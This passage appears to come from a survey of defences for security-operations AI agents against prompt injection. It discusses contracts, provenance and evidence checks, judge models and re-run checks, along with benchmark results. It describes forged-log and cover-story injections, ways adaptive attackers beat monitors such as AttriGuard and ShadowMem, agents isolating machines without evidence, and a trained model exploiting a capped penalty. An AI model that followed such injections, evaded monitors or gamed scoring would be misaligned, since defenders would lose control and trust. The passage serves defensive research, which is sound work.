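Like CaMeL, APEX decides what is allowed before the agent reads anything untrusted. A model turns the user's request into a contract rather than a program. The contract lists the permitted actions and how each argument may get its value, and the agent can then investigate in any order. For the earlier request, the contract would let the agent block one address, which would have to be the recurring outside destination in the firewall's records.

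When the agent proposes an action, APEX traces each argument back to the sources that the contract names and recomputes the value from what the tools returned. A proposal to block the gateway based on the captured server's log would fail, because the contract does not list that log as a source for the address. If several values fit the contract, a model chooses among them, so this step is not entirely mechanical.

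APEX also puts unique decoy tokens in place of some values in the text the agent reads, such as an account number the task does not need. If a token appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the contract does not allow, and APEX blocks the action. It can then give the task to a new agent that has not read the injected text.

Each of these designs has results on AgentDojo:

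| Design | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Unattacked tasks completed, undefended | Unattacked tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as rerun for APEX | 17.0% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 76.3% |
| ARGUS | 38.1% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| PROVISO | – | 0.3% | – | 87.6% |
| APEX | 17.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 86.6% |

Only CaMeL and APEX were tested under the same conditions, so all four cannot be ranked from the table. APEX also allowed no successful attacks on four of five other benchmarks and 0.56% on the fifth, and no adaptive attacks succeeded on the subsets where its developers tried them. On the benchmark with the attacker's tools, the contract provided nearly all the protection. Without it, 57.6% of attacks succeeded, almost as many as with no defence, while removing the decoys made no difference.

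These are the best figures for any of the designs, but they come from tasks that a contract can describe. *APEX* acknowledges that a task such as carrying out the to-do items in an email cannot be fully specified beforehand, because the user has let outside content determine what to do. It proposes limiting who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and asking the user when those limits change. An open-ended request to deal with an alert has much the same problem. APEX might work better for the last step of a response, after an analyst has decided what to block or isolate, than for the investigation before it.

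### Correct provenance, false value

A provenance check can show that an address came from a particular field, but not that the field's contents are true. Weng and colleagues encountered this limit when one of their informed attackers forged an entire invoice. The attacker's account was then the only one available, every link in the chain was consistent, and ARGUS approved the payment. They regard this as a failure of data integrity that auditing the agent's actions cannot fix. APEX's guarantee excludes a similar case, in which the user has authorised both the action and the source of its content, but the attacker controls that content.

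*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a gate that gave an agent a dangerous tool only when a particular value in the system's state authorised it. No injection succeeded in 240 attacked trials while the provenance of that value was intact. When injections could forge the value, a quarter of them succeeded, the same rate as with a version of the gate that ignored risk.

Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparison between records. Signatures would stop an outsider from inserting entries into the captured server's log, but not the intruder, because the server would sign the forged entries along with the real ones. Comparison is more promising. If the gateway had been sending the suspicious traffic, the firewall should have recorded it too, so a check that required both records would refuse the block when the firewall had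 none. The check would not catch real connections that the intruder made on purpose.

### Adoption in 2026

As of October 2026, almost all the published evidence for these designs came from research prototypes. The exception is Nguyen's single deployment. Peters-Gill and colleagues, Weng and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and APEX all used benchmarks with simulated services, none of which involves triaging alerts or containing an intrusion. None of these studies documents a commercial SOC product that traces every containment target to a trusted field, though security vendors may run similar checks without publishing them.

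In the simplest version, a SOC could require the agent to point to a field in the SIEM, which already parses addresses, account names and machine names, instead of typing a target. Code would then copy the value from that field and refuse the action if the field came only from the machine under investigation. This needs no planner, graph or trained network. It would stop the agent from blocking the gateway because of forged entries from the captured server, though an analyst would have to handle cases where that server has the only record of the real attacker.

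## Checking that the evidence supports the decision

Code that only checks whether an address came from a trusted field can approve a pointless block, because harmless addresses appear in those fields too. The SOC also needs to check whether the logs justify the action. A reasoning-consistency check is any test that compares an agent's stated reasoning with its proposed action, or compares either one with the evidence or with other runs of the model. Comparing the decision with the evidence is the easiest kind to automate, because a program can search the records already in the SIEM.

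### Four questions about a citation

Suppose the agent proposes to isolate the web server and cites an EDR entry showing an unfamiliar program opening the suspicious connections. A SOC can ask four questions about this citation.

| Question | What ordinary code can compare | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited event exist? | The citation with the stored logs | Nothing, if the match must be exact |
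| Does it concern the right target? | The machine in the entry with the machine in the proposed action | Whether two different names mean the same machine |
| Did the agent retrieve it before acting? | The order of the agent's searches and actions | Nothing |
| Does it support the conclusion? | A few known patterns | Almost everything else |

It is simple to check that evidence exists if the agent has to quote it. *Holmes* (2026) describes an agent for investigating floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Its prompt requires each piece of key evidence to include a passage copied word for word from the supplied material, so a program can search for it. The check becomes less reliable if a model does the comparing. *The Same Zero* (2026), which classifies defences by what their guarantees rest on, downgraded a citation-checking system called RARR because a model does the whole comparison,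 even though the system appears to test statements against sources.

But even a perfect existence check would not have caught the attacks that Canale's models dismissed, since they cited no invented events.

For the question about the target, *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) proposes that every target in an agent's report must appear in the logs the agent retrieved during that session. In 18 simulated attacks, the agents blocked an address in 13, and each time the blocked address and port belonged to the attacker. The researchers established this afterwards from the recorded searches, because their software does not yet refuse an action that fails the test. Matching names is the hard part, since one log may identify a machine by its address and another by its host name or user.

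In one of their trials, the same address received the company's monitoring traffic on one port and the attacker's connection on another. A check that compared only addresses would have approved a block that also cut off the monitoring. All 18 trials included attacks, so they don't show how often the agents would block something during ordinary work.

### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

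An entry can exist and name the right machine without supporting the decision. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which concerns judging what other agents have done, uses a separate model call to check whether the evidence supports the claim, without showing it any of the investigator's earlier reasoning. Its rules are stricter for claims containing words such as "all" or "none", which need evidence covering the whole set. Closing an alert often depends on such a claim. For example, "nothing malicious happened on this server" covers everything the server did, so one harmless-looking command line cannot establish it.

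Code can decide whether the evidence supports the decision for a few patterns that someone has written down in advance. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) use a program to correct the severity that a model assigns to an alert. For example, if the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account, the program sets the severity to critical whatever the model answered. They tested four models on 64 attacked alerts each. The models gave the wrong severity for 27% to 56% of the alerts without a defence, and for 5% to 13% with the rules and some cleaning of the text. Some of those errors were not caused by the attack. The share of all alerts that a model judged correctly before the attack but wrongly because of it was 19% to 25% without the defence and 2% to 6% with it.

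The researchers wrote the patterns by hand and acknowledge that they may not apply beyond the scenarios tested. The rules can also make a correct answer worse, because the program lowers a model's "critical" rating to "high" when a pattern for "high" severity matches and no pattern for "critical" does.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the agent found the evidence for it. *SIR-Bench* (2026) therefore counts findings that go beyond what the alert contained. On 794 cases, its agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. On the real attacks, it found only 41.9% of the additional facts that experts had validated.

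### OpenSec and the evidence-gated action rate

*Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, early 2026) measured whether agents look at the evidence before they act. Its simulator, OpenSec, lets an agent search logs and open emails and alerts. The agent can also isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report.

In OpenSec (2026), the attacker keeps advancing while the agent investigates. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The agent has 15 steps to investigate and respond. According to the OpenSec leaderboard, GPT-5.2 plays the attacker, though ordinary code fixes the order of the stages. Every scenario contains injected text, and every log entry, email and alert has a trust label. OpenSec scores only the actions the agent carries out, so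 it does not test whether the agent's explanation matches them.

The main measure is the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions taken after the agent fetched trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates a machine without first retrieving a trusted record that mentions it, the action counts as ungated, even if that was the right machine to isolate.

Barnes first reported four models, each run through 40 episodes at the standard difficulty.

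| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions with trusted evidence fetched first | Violations, context-fitted injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |

A context-fitted injection resembles normal SOC material, such as a security advisory or a log entry. Obvious injections, which are commands for the model to ignore its instructions, caused violations in only 0% to 7.5% of episodes. Pandey and Bhujang found the same pattern with direct overrides and forged authority.

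Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears the most careful model in the table mainly because it often took no containment action. It took none in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. In the 25 episodes where it acted, it was about as error-prone as the other three models. It took at least one wrong action in 18 of them (72%), compared with 70% to 82.5% for the others.

However, most individual actions were correct. Each of the four models took between 0.42 and 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one, so about 30% were wrong. A SOC would still find this intolerable, because it would have to undo a mistaken block or isolation after most incidents.

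### Naming the right attacker and isolating the wrong machine

Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, and that the wrong actions came alongside the right ones. This is possible because identifying the attacker and deciding what to contain are different tasks. An agent can correctly report that a stolen login led to one infected laptop, then isolate a second machine as well and block a harmless website as a precaution.

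GPT-5.2 did this repeatedly, isolating the machine that the attacker would move to next and blocking harmless billing and HR sites. Barnes thinks the model has learned from its training that such targets are valuable and acts on that expectation without checking. The figures fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 had fetched no trusted evidence for 62.5% of its actions, but only about 31% of its actions were wrong. At least half of the unchecked actions must therefore have been right, which makes the habit easy to mistake for investigation.

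Barnes also suspects that developers train models to be helpful and give them little reward for holding back. He cannot confirm this, since most developers don't publish their training methods. Some of the actions OpenSec counts as errors may also be defensible, such as isolating a machine that an intruder is about to reach, which an analyst might well do.

### What OpenSec's measures leave out

OpenSec detects a violation by matching strings. It counts an injection as successful if the agent's action contains something that appeared only in the injected text, such as a domain name. This works when the text asks the agent to block a harmless domain. But if the text persuades the agent to leave an infected machine connected, there is no action to search, and OpenSec doesn't count the success. The 15% to 25% in the table is therefore weak evidence about cover stories that lead to a dismissal.

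OpenSec's overall score has no penalty for missed containment, which Barnes deliberately left out to expose agents that contain too much. The score adds a point for a correct containment and subtracts half a point for a wrong one, but the deduction is capped at one point for each type of action. After an agent wrongly isolates two machines, wrongly isolating a third does not lower its score. When Barnes trained a small model on this score, it acted in 75% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70%. He concludes that the model had learned to act more often and incur the capped penalty. The percentages in the table are counted separately from the score, so the scoring rule does not distort them.

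The number of test scenarios is unclear. Barnes describes 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but reports 40 standard-difficulty episodes per model. Either each standard scenario ran twice or one of the counts is wrong. If each ran twice, the standard-difficulty results come from 20 distinct scenarios, not 40. Even with 40 independent episodes, a measured rate of 45% could reflect a true rate from about 31% to 60%.

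Newer models have since replaced all four in the table and the four that Barnes added in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had the best evidence-gated action rate of the eight, at 72.2%, followed by Opus 4.6 at 62.6%. They also had the highest rates of wrong containment, at 92.5% and 97.5% respectively. In episodes with context-fitted text, they violated the injection rule 42.5% and 45% of the time, far more often than the older models.

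So more checking did not prevent wrong actions. The evidence-gated action rate measures whether the agent retrieved trustworthy evidence about the target before acting. Even a log entry showing that the machine was behaving normally would count. A SOC could still enforce the rule in code by blocking containment until the agent has looked up the target, but that would only prevent actions taken without a lookup.

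### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

OpenSec's agents acted too readily, but a triage agent does more damage when it closes an alert about a real attack. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, using ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark published in October. They replayed recorded company logs through a working SIEM and gave an agent one alert at a time. The agent chose its own searches, then closed or escalated the alert. The main test used 1,247 alerts from four days of activity, of which 225 came from an attack.

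The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1. The simplest, which made up to three searches and then answered, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more computation but missed more, up to 70.2%. One of these, which investigated each alert three times and took the majority verdict, missed 54.2%.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. An agent that chose each search based on the last result closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned something. An empty search may only mean that the agent chose the wrong time window or misspelled a name. But most alerts are harmless, so closing them after an empty search is usually correct, which hides the flawed reasoning. Across the five approaches, closing alerts after empty searches led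 to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks.

Asking the model to review its own answer made its decisions less accurate overall. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The model made 74 of those 95 changes without any new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. Another approach, which had the model write and answer its own checking questions, corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

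The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches had returned records before a closure than before an escalation. A careful SOC would want the reverse, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but probably never at a closed one.

### AIDA and the source of its improvement

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these failures. One model, the Strategist, requests searches and must then give a verdict and cite the records that support it. It is instructed to treat a search that returns nothing as a gap in the evidence. A second model, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions or missing evidence. A third, the Judge, makes the final decision or orders another round of searches.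 The Judge can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated only 12 harmless ones. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds.

The researchers then removed parts of AIDA and tested it on 300 of the alerts. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall they report.

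| Who made the final decision | Attack alerts escalated, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Adversary, after the Strategist | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Judge, with no Adversary | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Judge, in the full system | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. The independent review mainly removed false alarms. In the main test, the Judge reversed 31 verdicts, all of which had escalated harmless alerts. It never reversed a Strategist verdict that dismissed a real attack, and it never triggered another round of searches.

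The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come from the way the Strategist gathers evidence. Its searches came back empty in 10 of the 225 investigations of attack alerts, compared with at least 97 for each of the five earlier approaches. The study does not show whether the improvement comes from the Strategist's instructions, the program that runs its searches, or the requirement to commit to a verdict. A SOC on a small budget could start with the Strategist and add the Judge if false alarms became a problem.

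The main test may also be too easy. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody at a new company would know this pattern in advance, but the researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so AIDA may have benefited from it.

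A second recording gives better evidence that the design transfers, because the attack was more varied and AIDA was not adjusted further. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed one alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, so the search returned just the original alert, and all three models accepted that as enough evidence.

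AIDA's performance depends heavily on the model it uses. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, it matched its GPT-4.1 results on the 300 alerts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only five of the 54 attack alerts.

### When the evidence is forged

ALERT-BENCH replays recorded attacks without adding text meant to deceive a model, so it tests whether an agent can work out what happened from accurate logs. In the gateway case, the citation of the forged entry passes all four checks: the entry exists in the SIEM, it concerns the gateway, the agent retrieved it before proposing the block, and it would support the block if it were true. A more careful reader would also accept the citation.

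StateFence blocks high-risk actions unless the agent cites at least two distinct sources. *SENTINEL-RL* has a similar rule, and both rules help only if the intruder does not control all the cited sources. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares describe attacks in which each item looks plausible alone but the items together lead to a false conclusion.

A signed log can also be incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but cannot reveal a missing entry or rule out a rewrite of the whole log. The paper classifies the fourth email as "undecidable" because the surviving records don't establish who sent it.

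An evidence check for containment needs the same third answer. When the captured server's log conflicts with the firewall's log, the program should escalate the conflict to an analyst and show both logs. To find such conflicts, the program must search the firewall's log itself, because a misled agent may never cite the record that contradicts its conclusion.

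## Comparing the stated reasoning with the action

A check can detect a conflict between an agent's explanation and its action without knowing which of the two is right. In the invented case, suppose the agent wrongly closes the alert about the web server. If its explanation calls the connections malicious, the explanation contradicts the closure, and the check can detect the mismatch. If its explanation says that the process is an approved health check, the check finds no mismatch, because the intruder's words shaped both the explanation and the closure.

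If the agent must put its verdict in a fixed field, ordinary code can catch the mismatch by refusing to close any alert whose verdict is not "benign". OpenSec's agents often identified the real attacker and then contained an extra machine, so code could also flag any machine that the agent isolates but never mentions in its explanation. But an agent may enter "benign" in the field and then describe a live attack in prose, which only a person or another model would notice.

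Researchers have built two kinds of check that are more ambitious. In one, a second model judges whether the action serves the task the agent was given. In the other, a program runs the agent again with the untrusted text weakened or removed. If the agent no longer takes the action, the program treats the text as the cause.

### A fixed table and a judge that can only refuse

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, combine a judge with a fixed rule. Their system, published in August, finds and repairs security problems in vehicles:

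1. Scanners, which use both fixed rules and a model, search the vehicle's code, logs and network layout for problems.
2. A decision model reads the findings and chooses a response level of none, soft, moderate or hard. Another component turns this into a list of actions.
3. For each action, a program consults a table of which kinds of action may serve which objectives.
4. A separate model, the judge, receives the objective, the action and a field called "context". It answers whether the action serves the objective and gives a reason.
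5. The action runs only if the table and the judge both approve it, and if it passes further checks on where its inputs came from and where it writes. After a refusal, the system plans again at a stronger response level.

The judge can therefore only add restrictions. If injected text leads it to approve an action, the table still applies. In a SOC, such a table could stop an agent from deleting files during a read-only investigation. It could not protect the network gateway, because blocking the gateway's address is the same kind of action as blocking an attacker's, and only the judge could distinguish the two.

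Petrovic and colleagues argue that an injection that corrupts the scanners or the decision model "still faces an untainted judge". Whether the judge is untainted depends on what the program puts in the context field, which the paper does not specify. Each scanner finding includes a short excerpt of the code or log as evidence. If the program copies that excerpt into the context, the intruder's words reach the judge too. If it leaves the excerpt out, the judge may receive only the agent's proposal to block an address to contain an intrusion, which sounds reasonable for any address. A SOC could instead fill the field with facts from its own records, such as the asset register's entry for the gateway.

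A misled judge could also refuse a good containment action. Each refusal raises the response level, so an intruder who can provoke refusals might push the system towards a harsher response than the incident needs. The table and the judge would still have to approve that response.

Like Agent-Lock's rules, the table and the judge check only actions, so they presumably cannot stop the system from dismissing an attack. The system also treats a malformed answer from the decision model as a decision to do nothing. This makes sense in a car, where an unwanted action could cause a crash, but in a SOC an intruder could prevent a response by garbling the answer.

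CyberLLM's memory of past incidents offers some protection here. A program compares the current incident with an earlier one by dividing the number of detection rules that fired in both by the number that fired in either. If the result is above 0.5 and a stronger response worked in the earlier incident, the program raises the response level. It never lowers the level. Suppose two rules fire in the health-check case, and an earlier incident triggered the same two and one more. The overlap is 2/3, so the program could raise "none" to a real response regardless of what the command line contained.

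The published evaluation measures how well the scanners find weaknesses planted in vehicle code and does not test any of these safeguards. The scanners found about 33 of 47 planted weaknesses and raised no false alarms on two clean files. The researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work.

### AlignmentCheck

Meta's judge, AlignmentCheck, reads the agent's reasoning. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an experimental part of an open-source security toolkit that Meta uses in its own products. After each step, the judge receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action with its reasoning, but not what the tools returned. It writes an observation and a short argument, then concludes whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.

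Under the standard prompt, the judge should flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request. It should let doubtful cases pass and accept unrelated actions with no apparent effect, such as waiting. This suits cases like an agent that is asked to plan a holiday but starts sending the user's chat history to a stranger. It suits triage badly, because closing an alert is a normal way to complete a triage request. The judge would probably accept the closure if the agent's reasoning described the alert as an "approved health check", and might accept it even if the reasoning described the alert as "malicious", because the judge is told to compare the action with the request and not with the reasoning. A SOC would have to add an instruction to check whether the action follows from the reasoning.

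Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the judge on 600 simulated tasks in smartphone-style apps, half of them attacked. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it caught over 83% of hijacked agents at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. They also applied it to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Unattacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
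| AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2, a small filter for known injection phrases | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The fall from 47.7% to 43.1% means that the judge wrongly flagged about a tenth of the runs in which the agent had completed a legitimate task, well above the false-alarm rate on Meta's own tasks. The AgentDojo runs also contained only one style of attack. The scoring counted an attack as stopped if the judge flagged any step, even one after the harmful action, but a warning is much less useful once the agent has already isolated the gateway.

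Smaller judges flagged far too much legitimate work, and they can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one of Meta's examples, an agent with a shopping task obeyed an injected request to list saved apartments. All six models that judged the action flagged it, and the smallest model's verdict counts as a success in a detection rate even though the model described the agent as searching for product numbers.

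Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that the judge is itself open to injection. Withholding tool results from it reduces the risk, but the agent may still repeat an attacker's words in its reasoning. Meta's team expects such repetition to help detection, since a hijacked agent often writes, for example, that it is transferring money because a website told it to. A triage agent might just as openly write that it is closing an alert because the command line names an approved health check, but a good analyst would justify closing a false alarm the same way.

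### Google's alignment critic

Google gives its judge even less information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action Chrome's browsing agent proposes. The critic compares the user's goal with metadata about the action. It receives no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot inject text into it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it returns feedback that the agent uses to plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes the critic in Chrome's auto browse feature similarly.

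Parker says Google continuously runs automated tests to measure attack success, but he publishes no detection or false-alarm rates. He presents the critic as one of several layers, along with limits on which sites the agent may use and user confirmation before purchases and messages.

The critic works best when the user's goal rules out most actions. If someone asks Chrome to buy a T-shirt, the critic needs little context to reject a step that opens their bank account. Alerts are harder to judge because closing the alert and isolating the server are both ordinary ways to resolve one. If the critic receives only the agent's proposal to close a particular alert, it has almost no basis for a decision. In the gateway case, metadata would help if it identified the address as the gateway's and the critic also had information that the company depends on the gateway.

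### Giving the judge a record of suspicious facts

A second model can keep a record of security-relevant facts, which gives the judge more context without showing it everything. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ShadowMem. Before each action, a memory model updates a short summary of the user's intent, the suspicious facts so far and any known attack pattern. The judge then uses that summary to approve or reject the action.

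They tested it on malicious users who make a series of harmless-looking requests that together leak or destroy data. With a small untrained judge reading the full record, 62.5% of these attacks succeeded. Training the judge cut this to 16.7%. Adding a trained memory lowered the rate to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. Without training, the same combination rejected every legitimate task. The attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that they tested only 24 attacks.

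An attacker who could read both the summary and the judge's reasons for each rejection succeeded 25% of the time. In one successful attack, the attacker tried to get the agent to delete a confidential strategy document that two colleagues were using. The request explained in advance every fact that the memory would flag as suspicious, claiming, for instance, that the file was an outdated copy and that the colleagues had already moved to the approved one. The memory recorded these explanations, and the judge approved the deletion.

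Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence works when the evidence comes from the agent's own record, but fails when an attacker can supply claims that the record cannot disprove. The health-check story fits the second case. Their attacker wrote the user's requests and saw the defence's internal notes, so an intruder has a harder task. But a judge that cannot look up the company's schedule of checks can test the story no better than the agent could.

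### Running the agent again

AttriGuard does not rely on the agent's explanation at all. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, published in March, reason that a hijacked model can invent a justification for whatever it has done, so asking it for its reasons is unsafe. They test what caused an action by changing what the agent reads:

1. The agent reads the tool results in full and proposes one or more tool calls.
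2. Another model rewrites the new tool results to weaken their influence. It turns structured data, such as something that resembles a function call, into plain prose. It also changes instructions into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional third rewrite weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.
3. The program runs the same agent again on the rewritten text. It keeps the record of earlier actions unchanged, so that the two runs do not drift apart for unrelated reasons.
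4. The program compares each original call with the calls from the second run. If no call uses the same tool, it blocks the original. If one matches exactly, it lets the original run. If only the details differ, a judge sees the user's task and the competing calls, and decides whether the original still fits the task.
5. For a blocked call, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

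The original action runs with its details intact, which matters because rewriting can lose information. In one test, an agent working only from rewritten text completed 61.8% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

Behind the procedure is a definition of how much the outside text influences an action *c*, which He and colleagues call its control effect:

control effect = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

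Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the action after reading the full text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability when the text can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. If removing the steering lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the control effect is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the effect is about 0.06. Commercial models usually do not provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead tests once whether the action appears again.

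A single re-run can mislead because a model's answer may change by chance, as some of Canale's triage verdicts did, and many such changes would be mistaken for the attacker's work. He et al. saw this problem mainly on long tasks. On travel tasks needing up to 18 tool calls, with no attack present, Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it. They suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged action instead of blocking it.

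### AttriGuard's results and cost

On AgentDojo, none of four styles of fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models tested. For two of those models, the table compares AttriGuard with CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before the agent reads any data. The times in the table are for tasks under attack.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Unattacked tasks completed | Average time per task |
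|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32.4 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165.5 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14.2 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 0% | 54.3% | 41.2 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 105.4 s |

An agent with AttriGuard takes about three times as long as an undefended one. On Llama, it also processed about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the model that does the rewriting. A SOC could reduce this overhead by running the check only when the agent is about to close an alert or take a containment action.

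The comparison also included PromptGuard, the filter from Meta's toolkit. With it in place, 9.6% of attacks on Gemini still succeeded. The comparison did not include AlignmentCheck, so the detection figures for that judge still come from Meta itself.

He and colleagues then gave an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. On Gemini, it beat MELON, an earlier re-execution check, in 82.0% of cases. Even without an adaptive attacker, MELON's results vary widely between models. Wang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 0.7% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 20.7% with Qwen3 and 42.1% with Llama 3.3.

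The few attacks that beat AttriGuard all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker stopped giving instructions and only mentioned that more information was available there. Visiting the site was a plausible step in the user's task, so the agent chose it in the second run too.

In triage, nearly everything an intruder wants is a plausible step in the task. A triage agent closes alerts all day, and blocking an address is a normal part of containment. An example from the paper shows the limit more clearly. A user asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. AttriGuard is designed to stop the page from causing an email to Carol, but the page may legitimately determine whether the email goes to Alice or Bob. Logs can likewise legitimately determine whether an agent closes an alert or isolates a server, and an intruder only needs to influence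 that choice.

### Weakening or removing log text

In the health-check case, AttriGuard would probably rewrite the command line as a statement that the text describes the process as an approved health check. The claim would remain because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts and the cover story contains no instruction to weaken. If the agent believed the claim the first time, it may well believe it again, and the closure would pass the check.

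If the agent writes "malicious" but closes the alert by mistake, AttriGuard does not detect the contradiction because it compares only the actions from its two runs. It would flag the closure if the second run happened to choose a different action. A judge that compared the agent's explanation with its action could catch the error directly.

Removing attacker-written fields altogether would eliminate the cover story but also remove evidence. The table gives untested predictions for four cases.

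| Original decision | What is left after removal | Second run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the alert because of the intruder's false health-check story | Regular connections to an unfamiliar address | Keeps the alert open | The check rightly flags the closure |
| Close a similar alert because of an administrator's true explanation | Regular connections to an unfamiliar address | Keeps the alert open | The check wrongly flags the closure |
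| Block the sender of a web request containing SQL injection | What looks like an ordinary request | Does nothing | The check wrongly refuses the block |
| Close an alert about that request because its text claims approval | What looks like an ordinary request | Closes the alert | The check wrongly accepts the closure |

If an action disappears when text is removed, this therefore shows only that the text affected the decision, not that it was deceptive. In the last row, removing the text deletes both the lie and the evidence of the attack, so the agent still makes the wrong decision.

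Removing intruder-controlled text works better when independent evidence remains. In the gateway case, a program could rerun the agent without anything the captured server reported. The agent would probably no longer propose blocking the gateway, because the forged entries were its only basis for doing so. A SOC could apply this test cautiously by sending an alert to an analyst whenever the agent would close it with the intruder-controlled text but not without it. For containment, the SOC could show the analyst which text the action depends on instead of refusing the action automatically. Analysts would have more cases to review, and the test would still miss attacks whose only evidence is in the removed fields.

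He and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with material that isn't natural language, where the same formal structure may carry both the evidence and the attacker's influence. Many log fields are like this. AttriGuard also excludes attacks that only change what an agent writes, so it would not protect a triage agent that recommends a verdict without calling a tool.

### Evidence from security alerts

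None of the reported attack-success or detection rates for these judges and re-runs comes from tests on security alerts. AlignmentCheck, ShadowMem and AttriGuard were tested on tasks such as banking, messaging and office work, and Google published no rates. CyberLLM is built for security, but its evaluation measures the scanners, not the judge. The closest result on alerts is for AIDA's Adversary, which was never tested on text meant to deceive a model.

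Results from general benchmarks may not hold for security alerts, because some defences that work on one general benchmark fail on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined filters that look for injections in the text an agent reads. With false alarms held to 1%, one filter, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection on a benchmark of emails and tables, but almost none in the outputs of an agent's tools. Judges and re-runs work differently from filters, but they also depend on how a model reads unfamiliar text.

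Even general benchmarks are a poor fit for testing such judges. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) argues that a proper test needs realistic records of agents at work, labeled by people or fixed rules rather than by another model, and finds no benchmark that meets all its requirements. The records it adapted from two existing benchmarks averaged just over two steps each, whereas OpenSec allows 15 steps for a single attack.

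## Comparing several proposed responses

A model that makes up a response to an incident will often make up a different one if asked again, so a program can request several candidate responses and take no action when the model's predictions about them disagree. AttriGuard also compares repeated runs, but it weakens the untrusted text before the second run, while this method generates every candidate from the same logs.

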